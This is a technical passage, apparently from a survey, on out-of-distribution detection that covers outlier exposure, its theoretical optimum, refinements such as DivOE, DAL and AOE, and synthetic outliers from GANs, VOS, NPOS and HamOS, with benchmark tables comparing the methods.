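Write $q_k(x)$ for the softmax probability that the network gives to class $k$ out of $K$. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k(x')\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of the ID input $x$, $x'$ is an auxiliary outlier, and $\lambda$ is now a weight instead of a detection threshold. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. If the cat-dog classifier answers "cat" with 99% confidence for a picture of a chair, the term is −½(log 0.99 + log 0.01) ≈ 2.31. If it gives each animal 50%, the term is 0.69. After training, the detector can use MSP as its score.

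Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned trained classifiers, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and $\lambda = 1$ for text. They chose $\lambda$ using artificial outliers, such as noise and ID images cut into shuffled tiles, to avoid tuning on the test outliers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five to ten test sets, depending on the ID data. The last three rows are for density models, with likelihood as the outlier score.

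| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | WikiText-2 | 0.827 | 0.977 |
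| TREC (questions by type) | WikiText-2 | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| SST (film reviews) | WikiText-2 | 0.616 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.658 | 0.837 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | WikiText-2 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | WikiText-2 | 0.812 | 0.992 |

ImageNet-22K is a collection with about 22,000 classes, from which they removed the images in ImageNet-1K. WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles.

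A density model has no class probabilities to even out. For PixelCNN++, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compared an ID image with an outlier and penalised the model unless the outlier's negative log-likelihood was higher by at least one unit per pixel:

$$\max\{0,\; N_{\text{pixels}} + \text{nll}(x) - \text{nll}(x')\}$$

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood, $x$ is the ID image and $x'$ is the outlier.

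This training partly fixes the likelihood paradox. The AUROC of PixelCNN++ rose from 0.158 to 0.758 with SVHN as the outliers, and from 0.524 to 0.685 with CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 classifier gained less from the same auxiliary images because it started from a much higher AUROC, but its final AUROC was still well above that of PixelCNN++, at 0.984 on SVHN and 0.933 on CIFAR-100.

The averages hide some near-OOD failures. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, tested with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC barely moved, from 0.754 to 0.757. For the Places365 classifier, tested on 69 kinds of scene that Places365 lacks, AUROC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. Much of the average gain on these datasets comes from noise, textures and other far-OOD images.

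Fine-tuning with the outliers raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. When Hendrycks and colleagues included the outliers from the start of training instead, the error fell to 4.26% and detection improved further, but training took longer.

### What the trained classifier estimates

The loss is simple enough to work out what a perfectly trained classifier would do. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the ID data and the auxiliary outliers, and let $p(k \mid x)$ be the probability that an ID input $x$ has label $k$. If the network is flexible enough, we can minimise the loss separately at each $x$. The part that depends on the output there is

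$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log q_k(x)$$

Because the $q_k$ must sum to one, this is smallest when each $q_k$ is proportional to the weight in its bracket. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, which gives

$$q_k^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

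Writing $d(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x) / [p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)]$ makes the result easier to read:

$$q_k^*(x) = d(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \big(1 - d(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

The classifier's output is a mix of its usual prediction and a uniform distribution over the classes. The more $x$ looks like an auxiliary outlier rather than ID data, the more weight the uniform distribution gets. The table shows this calculation for ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$.

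| Density ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ | Top label probability $p(k \mid x)$ | $d(x)$ | Confidence (MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The input in the second row might be a photograph of both a cat and a dog. It is as typical of the ID data as the first, but its confidence is lower than that of the third, which is just as likely to be an outlier. Because MSP still depends on how clear the label is, outlier exposure doesn't fully answer Li and colleagues' complaint that logits mix two kinds of uncertainty.

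The density ratio is a likelihood ratio like the one Ren and colleagues use, with the auxiliary set serving as the background model. The classifier learns the ratio without estimating either density, so it doesn't have to model every pixel. The ratio avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection that densities depend on the choice of coordinates, but choosing an auxiliary set still involves an assumption about the outliers.

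That assumption matters most where both densities are close to zero. An X-ray, for example, is unlike both CIFAR-10 photographs and most pictures on the web. Both weights in the loss almost vanish at such an input, so the network could give it any output without a noticeable penalty. The output depends on how the network generalizes from other inputs. The emoji result shows that this can go well, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

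### Discriminators, extra classes and energy margins

The most direct way to learn the density ratio is to train a binary discriminator to output 1 for ID inputs and 0 for outliers. With the same weight $\lambda$ on the outliers, its optimal output is $d(x)$. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a related design, a classifier with an additional output that estimates the classifier's confidence. Training this output with outliers raised its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.869 to 0.937.

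Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for outliers. The same calculation as before gives the optimum:

$$q_{K+1}^*(x) = 1 - d(x), \qquad q_k^*(x) = d(x)\,p(k \mid x) \quad \text{for } k \leq K$$

The probability of the extra class therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the discriminator does.

Liu and colleagues also proposed training their energy score $S$ on outliers. The added loss is

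$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{in}} - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[\max(0,\, S(x') - m_{\text{out}})^2\big]$$

It pushes ID scores above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and outlier scores below the lower margin $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of 10 and 5, the CIFAR-10 photograph that scored 11.19 would incur no penalty, while an outlier that scored 7.11 would incur a penalty of (7.11 − 5)² ≈ 4.5.

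This loss looks quite different, but it leads to much the same place. Adding a constant to every logit changes the energy score without changing the class probabilities, so the network can choose the score freely at each input. Minimising the two squared terms at $x$ gives

$$S^*(x) = m_{\text{out}} + (m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

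With the same margins, a density ratio of 9 gives a score of 9.5 and a ratio of 0.1 gives about 5.5. With unlimited data and perfect training, the discriminator, the extra class and the energy margins would therefore rank all inputs identically. MSP would differ only because it also depends on label certainty. Any other difference in practice must come from how well a real network learns the ratio.

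The experiments mostly fit this. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared plain outlier exposure with OCL, a method that uses an extra class, in *AOE*. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, the two methods' average AUROCs differed by at most 0.023, and neither was always higher. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, had found an extra class less competitive.

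Results for energy margins vary more. On CIFAR-10, *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an FPR@95 of 18.2% for energy margins and 13.8% for plain exposure. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite order, with 3.5% for energy margins and 4.7% for plain exposure. The auxiliary outliers came from Tiny ImageNet in the first paper and 80 Million Tiny Images in the second, so the auxiliary set seems to matter at least as much as the loss.

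### Choosing the outliers

The variety of the auxiliary outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which resembles AUROC but accounts for the rarity of outliers. The area was 0.785 with ten classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. Detection also hardly changed when they used only 50,000 of the 80 million web images.

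The network learns little from outliers that are too easy to distinguish from ID data. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly after they made the Wikipedia sentences look more like the ID text, because the network could no longer rely on superficial differences.

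Researchers have also had to replace the most popular auxiliary set, 80 Million Tiny Images. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that it fell out of use because it contains biased and offensive images. They used a cleaned subset of 300,000 images prepared by the inventors of outlier exposure. Results from the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

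Hard-example mining concentrates training on the outliers that are most difficult for the current network. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise. NTOM, the version of ATOM without adversarial perturbations, also selects informative outliers greedily. Zhu and colleagues reported that its FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 was 27.6%, against 27.7% for plain outlier exposure, and that on CIFAR-10 it was worse, at 17.8% against 13.8%.

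A greedy method can keep selecting outliers near the same part of the boundary between ID data and outliers. POEM is designed to avoid this by using posterior sampling. It maintains a probability distribution over possible boundaries, draws one at random, and trains on outliers close to it. Different draws yield outliers from different regions.

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues measured an average FPR@95 of 34.8% for POEM, 36.3% for energy margins and 43.1% for plain exposure. But on a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, POEM accepted 35.1% of the outliers, compared with 29.4% for plain exposure.

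### Extending the outliers

Selection is limited to outliers already in the auxiliary set. New ones can be generated from scratch, but several methods alter real outliers instead.

MixOE blends an ID image with an outlier and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = w\,x + (1 - w)\,x', \qquad \tilde y = w\,y + (1 - w)\,\mathcal{U}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform label and $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With ten classes, a picture that is 70% cat gets a target of 0.73 for "cat" and 0.03 for every other class. Training on these targets makes the network's confidence fall gradually as images become less like the ID data.

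MixOE was designed for fine-grained problems, such as detecting unfamiliar bird species, and it doesn't work well everywhere. Zhu and colleagues report that it was slightly better than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (an FPR@95 of 13.6% against 13.8%) but much worse on CIFAR-100 (35.3% against 27.7%).

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) blend the logits of two images instead of their pixels in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also add a consistency term that penalises the network when the blended logits differ from the logits of the blended image. They tested the method on birds, aircraft and butterflies, holding out some classes as outliers.

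| Method, birds as ID data | AUROC | FPR@95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mixing (MixOE) | 0.993 | 3.5% | 84.9% |
| Pixel mixing with consistency | 0.998 | 0.4% | 79.6% |
| Logit mixing | 0.976 | 12.8% | 82.8% |
| Logit mixing with consistency | 0.998 | 0.8% | 81.5% |

Logit mixing alone made detection worse. The gain came from the consistency term, which also improved pixel mixing and brought both methods to the same AUROC. The term lowered accuracy on birds with both methods. The baseline AUROC of 0.993 leaves little room to rank the methods, and Shinohara and colleagues don't compare them with plain outlier exposure.

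The DivOE method of Zhu and colleagues makes existing outliers harder to detect. It alters some of the outliers in each batch using projected gradient descent, a procedure also used in adversarial attacks, so that the network becomes more confident about them. The network then trains on the altered and unaltered outliers together. An altered picture of a chair still shows a chair, so the uniform label remains correct.

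DivOE lowered FPR@95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. Altering every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than plain exposure, and very large changes made it about the same as plain exposure. Training evidently requires ordinary outliers as well as difficult ones.

### Augmenting the whole distribution

Wang and colleagues begin with a bound on the error that matters, the one on test outliers. Let $R(\hat\theta)$ be the expected loss on ID data plus $\lambda$ times the expected loss on test outliers, for a network trained on $n$ ID examples and $m$ auxiliary outliers. Under certain assumptions, with high probability,

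$$R(\hat\theta) \leq \min_\theta\big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\big] + \lambda L\, W(p_{\text{test}}, p_{\text{out}}) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $L$ limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as an input moves. More data shrinks the last two terms but not the $W$ term, so adding a million more web photographs of the same kind can't compensate for test outliers that look nothing like them.

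The DAL method trains the network on the worst-case distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers. This replaces $W$ in the bound with $\max(W - \rho, 0)$. If the test outliers are at a distance of 5 from the auxiliary outliers and $\rho$ is 3, the remaining distance is 2. However, the first term of the bound grows because the network has to handle more difficult outliers.

Searching over all distributions is impossible, so DAL uses a mathematical equivalence to search separately for each outlier instead. It looks for the change to the outlier's features that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the size of the change. If the average change exceeds $\rho$, DAL increases the penalty for the next batch.

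DAL reduced the average FPR@95 from 43.1% with plain exposure to 29.7% on CIFAR-100, and from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10. The theory doesn't determine the best $\rho$, because nobody can measure the distance to outliers that haven't appeared yet. Wang and colleagues chose $\rho$ using validation data from the ID and auxiliary sets, and found that training could fail if both $\rho$ and the step size of the search were large.

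### Changing what the network learns from an outlier

All of these methods except the extra class and the energy margins use the uniform label. Wan and colleagues argue that this label discards information. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck far more than a cat. Training the network to assign the bus equal probability across the three classes may damage the features it uses to recognise trucks.

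Their method, AOE, uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. Suppose the school bus has logits of 0 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 4 for "truck". The ordinary softmax gives "truck" a probability of 0.96. At $T = 4$, the target is 0.58 for "truck" and 0.21 for each animal, which still reflects the bus's resemblance to a truck but with less confidence.

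AOE learns the temperature $T$ during training. One term of the loss pulls the target towards the uniform distribution, which favours a high $T$, and another pulls the target and the network's output together, which favours a $T$ near 1. Wan and colleagues keep $T$ between 1 and 10.

They support the idea with a theorem that strongly evening out the predictions lowers an upper bound on the gap between ID and outlier scores. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the gap itself shrinks. By the earlier derivation, a perfect classifier trained with uniform labels can already separate ID data from outliers by their density ratio. If soft labels help, it is probably because they make good features easier to learn from limited data.

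Fixing the temperature $T$ at 4.5 instead of learning it works nearly as well in some tests. On far-OOD images, the fixed version had an FPR@95 of 11.4% for CIFAR-10 and 46.3% for CIFAR-100, compared with 10.6% and 46.1% for the learned version. On CIFAR-100, however, its results varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points against 2.3. Learning the temperature may therefore matter more for stability than for average performance.

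Tamang and colleagues keep the uniform label but add a penalty based on the difference in confidence between the ID images and the outliers in a batch. The penalty drops to zero once this difference is large enough. They add it because plain exposure lowers the classifier's average confidence on outliers but still leaves some outliers with higher confidence than ID images.

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move the training signal from the class probabilities to the features. Their method, RecOE, learns two low-dimensional subspaces, one that captures the main variation among ID features and one that does the same for auxiliary outliers. If the columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace $j$, the reconstruction error of a feature vector $z$ is

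$$E_j(z) = \lVert z - U_j U_j^\top z \rVert^2, \qquad S(z) = E_{\text{aux}}(z) - E_{\text{in}}(z)$$

An ID input should be easy to reconstruct from the ID subspace and hard to reconstruct from the other subspace, which gives it a high score. The loss trains the network and both subspaces together. It rewards each subspace for fitting its own data, penalises it for fitting the other subspace's data too well, and discourages shared directions.

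In RecOE, an unfamiliar input with no component in either subspace is the counterpart of a point where both densities vanish. If we ignore the difference between the subspaces' centres, the score simplifies to $\lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top z\rVert^2 - \lVert U_{\text{aux}}^\top z\rVert^2$. If the features also have length 1, such an input scores 0, halfway between a perfect ID input at 1 and a perfect auxiliary outlier at −1. Whether the detector rejects it depends on how tightly the ID scores cluster.

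### How much the refinements add

The next table gives the average FPR@95 from two sets of experiments. Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary outliers, and Wang and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images. DOE creates harder outliers indirectly by perturbing the network's weights. The mining row shows NTOM in the first two columns and ATOM in the last two.

| Method (FPR@95, %) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 80 Million | CIFAR-100, 80 Million |
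|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 52.2 | 79.7 | 50.2 | 78.6 |
| Plain outlier exposure | 13.8 | 27.7 | 4.7 | 43.1 |
| Energy margins | 18.2 | 27.9 | 3.5 | 36.3 |
| Outlier mining | 17.8 | 27.6 | 2.8 | 37.8 |
| POEM | 17.8 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 34.8 |
| DOE | 7.4 | 30.7 | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| MixOE | 13.6 | 35.3 | – | – |
| DivOE | 11.7 | 24.8 | – | – |
| DAL | – | – | 2.7 | 29.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using outliers at all. On CIFAR-100, plain exposure cuts FPR@95 by 52 percentage points in one experiment and 35 in the other, while the best refinement in the table cuts it by another 3 or 13 points. Combining DivOE with DOE reached an FPR@95 of 20.3% in the first experiment, but the classifier's accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 75.4% for plain exposure.

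Researchers also tend to get the best results from their own method. Wan and colleagues partly check for this by rerunning several methods on the OpenOOD benchmark with a ResNet-18.

| Method (FPR@95, %) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
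| LogitNorm, no outliers | 29.3 | 13.8 | 62.9 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 25.3 |
| Plain outlier exposure | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| Extra class (OCL) | 22.6 | 14.4 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 34.3 |
| MixOE | 51.5 | 33.8 | 55.2 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 40.1 |
| DOE | 20.4 | 15.6 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| DAL | 20.9 | 21.4 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 51.9 | 35.8 |
| AOE | 17.4 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 33.1 |

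DAL's large lead disappears here. It clearly beats plain outlier exposure on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 but is well behind it on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. AOE improves on plain exposure in every column, though by less than one percentage point on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. AOE, too, was tested by its inventors, which gives it an advantage.

Outlier exposure itself helps little on ImageNet-200. Using the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as auxiliary outliers lowered FPR@95 by only 2.2 percentage points on near-OOD images and 0.2 on far-OOD images. LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training and uses no outliers, has a far-OOD FPR@95 of 25.3%, lower than any of the exposure methods. Zhu and colleagues report a larger reduction on ImageNet, from 75.2% to 61.9%, but their fine-tuned classifier was also more accurate than the original (75.9% against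 68.7%), so the outliers may not account for all of the improvement.

The near-OOD results on CIFAR probably overstate how well outlier exposure works. Wan and colleagues took their auxiliary outliers from Tiny ImageNet-597, and one of the two near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet. Both Tiny ImageNet sets consist of ImageNet pictures, so although their classes don't overlap, the images may share traces of the same processing. On CIFAR-100, exposure gives a lower FPR@95 on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images, but one would expect the opposite if resemblance to the ID data determined the difficulty.

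Plain exposure had an average AUROC of 0.883 on those near-OOD images. Averaging near-perfect detection of Tiny ImageNet with the 0.757 that Hendrycks and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, where exposure had barely helped, would give about the same figure. Repeating the test with auxiliary outliers from an unrelated source would show how much of the near-OOD gain remains.

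## Generating the outliers instead of collecting them

Outlier exposure depends on finding suitable outliers, which isn't always possible. A hospital with an X-ray classifier may have no collection of unfamiliar scans, and photographs from the web differ so obviously from X-rays that the network would learn little from them. A large collection may also contain images from ID classes, and unless someone removes them, training will lower the classifier's confidence on inputs it should accept. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes real outlier datasets as costly and sometimes infeasible to obtain.

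Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches by fitting a generative model to the ID data and using it to produce the outliers. The model's likelihoods don't have to be reliable for this, because a classifier or discriminator makes the final decision.

### Images from a generative adversarial network

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed generating outliers a year before Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure. Their loss on outliers equals the outlier exposure loss up to a constant. They argued that outliers close to the ID data are the most useful, and illustrated this with two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. When they spread 100 training outliers over the whole square, the network stayed overconfident around the two classes. When they drew the 100 outliers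 from a central square 40 units wide, the network was confident only on the two classes, and was uncertain even in the outer region, where it had seen no outliers.

To produce nearby outliers, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$, which tries to distinguish real images from generated ones. Lee and colleagues added a first term to the usual objective:

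$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, q(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1 - D(x'))]$$

Here $q(x')$ is the classifier's output for a generated image $x'$, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution and $\beta$ is a weight. The new term pushes the generator towards images for which the classifier's output is close to uniform, while the other two terms keep the images close to the ID data. Together, the terms should lead the generator to produce images at the edge of the ID data. Training alternates between the discriminator, the generator and the classifier, which learns to give the generated images uniform probabilities.

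The table shows how many photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, a 13-layer network accepted as ID.

| ID data (FPR@95) | No outliers | Real outliers | GAN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 89.5% (SVHN) | 60.9% |
| SVHN | 53.7% | 0.0% (CIFAR-10) | 1.1% |

House numbers were poor training outliers for CIFAR-10. The classifier learned to reject other house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at rejecting scenes. For SVHN, real photographs worked at least as well as the GAN. Generated outliers therefore helped most where the real ones were unsuitable, though the 60.9% error rate is still high.

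The generator may also miss much of the edge. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) points out that in Lee and colleagues' toy demonstration, the classifier had already trained on outliers near the data, so it could guide the generator to them. Without that training, the generated points covered only part of the edge in two dimensions, even after much tuning. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) reports better coverage from perturbing each training example in chosen directions.

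A GAN that works too well is also a problem. If the generator reproduces the ID distribution exactly, real and generated images have the same density everywhere, so the best discriminator outputs ½ for every input. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, avoid this partly by adding real outliers to the discriminator's training:

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}[\log(1 - D(x'))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

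Kong and Ramanan's OpenGAN uses a GAN's discriminator as the detector. It works better on features from a trained classifier than on pixels. A variant, OpenGAN-0, sets the weight on real outliers, $\lambda_o$, to 0, so it trains without them. Kong and Ramanan tested this variant by splitting the classes of one dataset into known and unknown ones.

| Detector (AUROC) | SVHN | CIFAR | Tiny ImageNet |
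|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.886 | 0.757 | 0.577 |
| Nearest neighbour, features | 0.888 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.795 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.907 |

OpenGAN-0 still needs real outliers to choose which version of the discriminator to keep. The discriminator gets better and then worse as the generator improves, and neither the final version nor the one with the lowest training error worked, so Kong and Ramanan had to pick the version that performed best on a validation set of real outliers. They report that outliers from a different source than the test set work well enough. That makes the requirement modest, but a hospital with no unfamiliar scans couldn't meet it.

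### Feature vectors from low-density regions

A feature vector has far fewer dimensions than an image, which makes it easier to generate. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a covariance shared by all classes, as the Mahalanobis score does. They update the means $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$ during training from the 1,000 most recent feature vectors of each class. A virtual outlier for class $k$ is a sample from that class's Gaussian with a density below a small threshold:

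$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma), \qquad \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma) < \epsilon$$

In practice, virtual outlier synthesis draws 10,000 samples per class and keeps the one with the lowest density. In 512 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a Gaussian sample from its mean averages 512, and the most extreme of 10,000 samples reaches about 640. The distance itself is the square root of these values, so the virtual outlier is only about 12% farther from the class mean than a typical in-distribution vector.

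The last layer of the network turns $v$ into logits, which give its energy $E(v)$. A small network $\phi$ then maps energies to a number that should be high for outliers and low for ID inputs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1 + e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss. If $\phi$ gives a virtual outlier the value 2, the penalty is 0.13, and if it gives −2, the penalty is 2.13. After training, the detector uses $-\phi(E(x))$ as its score.

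Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detectors, which find and label individual objects in a picture. The ID data were the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, and the outliers came from the COCO dataset. Every row below uses a ResNet-50, which allows a direct comparison with real outliers.

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 0.837 |
| GAN images | 0.837 |
| ID features with added noise | 0.680 |
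| Background regions of the pictures (best variant) | 0.773 |
| Random Gaussian vectors | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |
| Real images, plain outlier exposure | 0.902 |

VOS achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from real outliers without using any. The standard deviation of its AUROC across runs was 0.012, so the remaining gap of 0.015 between VOS and real outliers is not much larger than the noise. But random vectors, which require no model of the ID data, gave almost half as much improvement as VOS.

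The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable. With a WideResNet, VOS had an average FPR@95 of 24.9%, compared with 51.1% for MSP and 33.0% for the energy score without outliers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, MSP had nearly the same FPR@95, and standard outlier exposure with 80 Million Tiny Images reduced it to 4.7%. The experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that real outliers worked much better on CIFAR-10. The GAN method was unstable in Du and colleagues' reruns. Its FPR@95 was 37.3% with the WideResNet but 83.7% with a DenseNet, where MSP had 48.7%.

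Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) dropped the Gaussian assumption in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*. Their method, NPOS, finds the ID vectors farthest from their $k$-th nearest neighbours, adds random noise to each several times, and keeps the noisy copy farthest from the ID data. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 100 ImageNet classes and compared NPOS with a version of VOS that differed only in how it generated the outliers. FPR@95 was 5.8% for NPOS and 15.1% for VOS.

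Much of that result depends on the classification loss, which pulls each ID image towards the text embedding of its class name. When Tao and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary classification loss, NPOS's FPR@95 rose to 17.9%, matching the nearest-neighbour score on a classifier fine-tuned without outliers. NPOS's advantage over the modified VOS shrank on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where its FPR@95 was 37.9% against 41.3% and both methods had an AUROC of 0.912.

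Feature-space outliers are also limited because, unlike real images, they don't show the network how unfamiliar objects look, only where unfamiliar features might lie. If the network places dogs inside the cluster of cats, as in the three-class experiment, a tighter boundary around that cluster will still include the dogs. Training on ID data might separate them as a side effect, but the virtual outliers don't directly encourage it.

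### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

VOS and NPOS both sample close to existing classes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such outliers lack variety. Their method, HamOS, maps each image to a vector of length one, so that all vectors lie on a sphere, and sends a moving point across it. For two neighbouring classes $u$ and $v$, it measures how unfamiliar a point $z$ is by its average distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector of each class:

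$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert z - z_{u(k)} \rVert + \lVert z - z_{v(k)} \rVert\big), \qquad U(z) = -\log P(z)$$

The point behaves like a ball rolling over a surface of height $U$, which is lowest far from both classes. With a momentum $r$, its total energy is $H(z, r) = U(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$. The sampling rule has five steps:

1. Start at the midpoint between the two class means, rescaled to length one.
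2. Draw a random momentum and remove the part that points off the sphere.
3. Take three small steps. In each, adjust the momentum down the slope of $U$, move the point along the sphere, and adjust the momentum again.
4. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$, unless its estimated probability of belonging to an ID class is more than about 1.1 times that of the starting point.
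5. Return to step 2, for five rounds in total, and collect the positions.

The ball's total energy would stay constant if the steps were infinitely small, so the energy test in step 4 rejects few moves. HamOS pairs every class with its four nearest neighbours, which yields up to 200 outliers per training step on CIFAR-10.

Li and Zhang's description of these outliers as lying between classes may fit only the starting points. A random momentum in the 128 dimensions they use has a length of about 11. With their step size of 0.1, each step turns the point through about 65 degrees, so it soon travels well beyond the gap between two classes. This would at least give the variety they wanted.

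The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log q_j(z_i)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is a contrastive loss called CIDER, which pulls each ID vector towards the mean of its class and pushes the class means apart. In the third, $q_j(z_i)$ is the softmax probability of class $j$ for outlier $i$, computed from the outlier's similarity to each class mean.

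The printed formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ seems to have the wrong sign, since outlier exposure uses the same expression with a minus sign in front. Minimising it as printed would make the network more confident on outliers, but Li and Zhang say they want to make outliers unlikely under every ID class.

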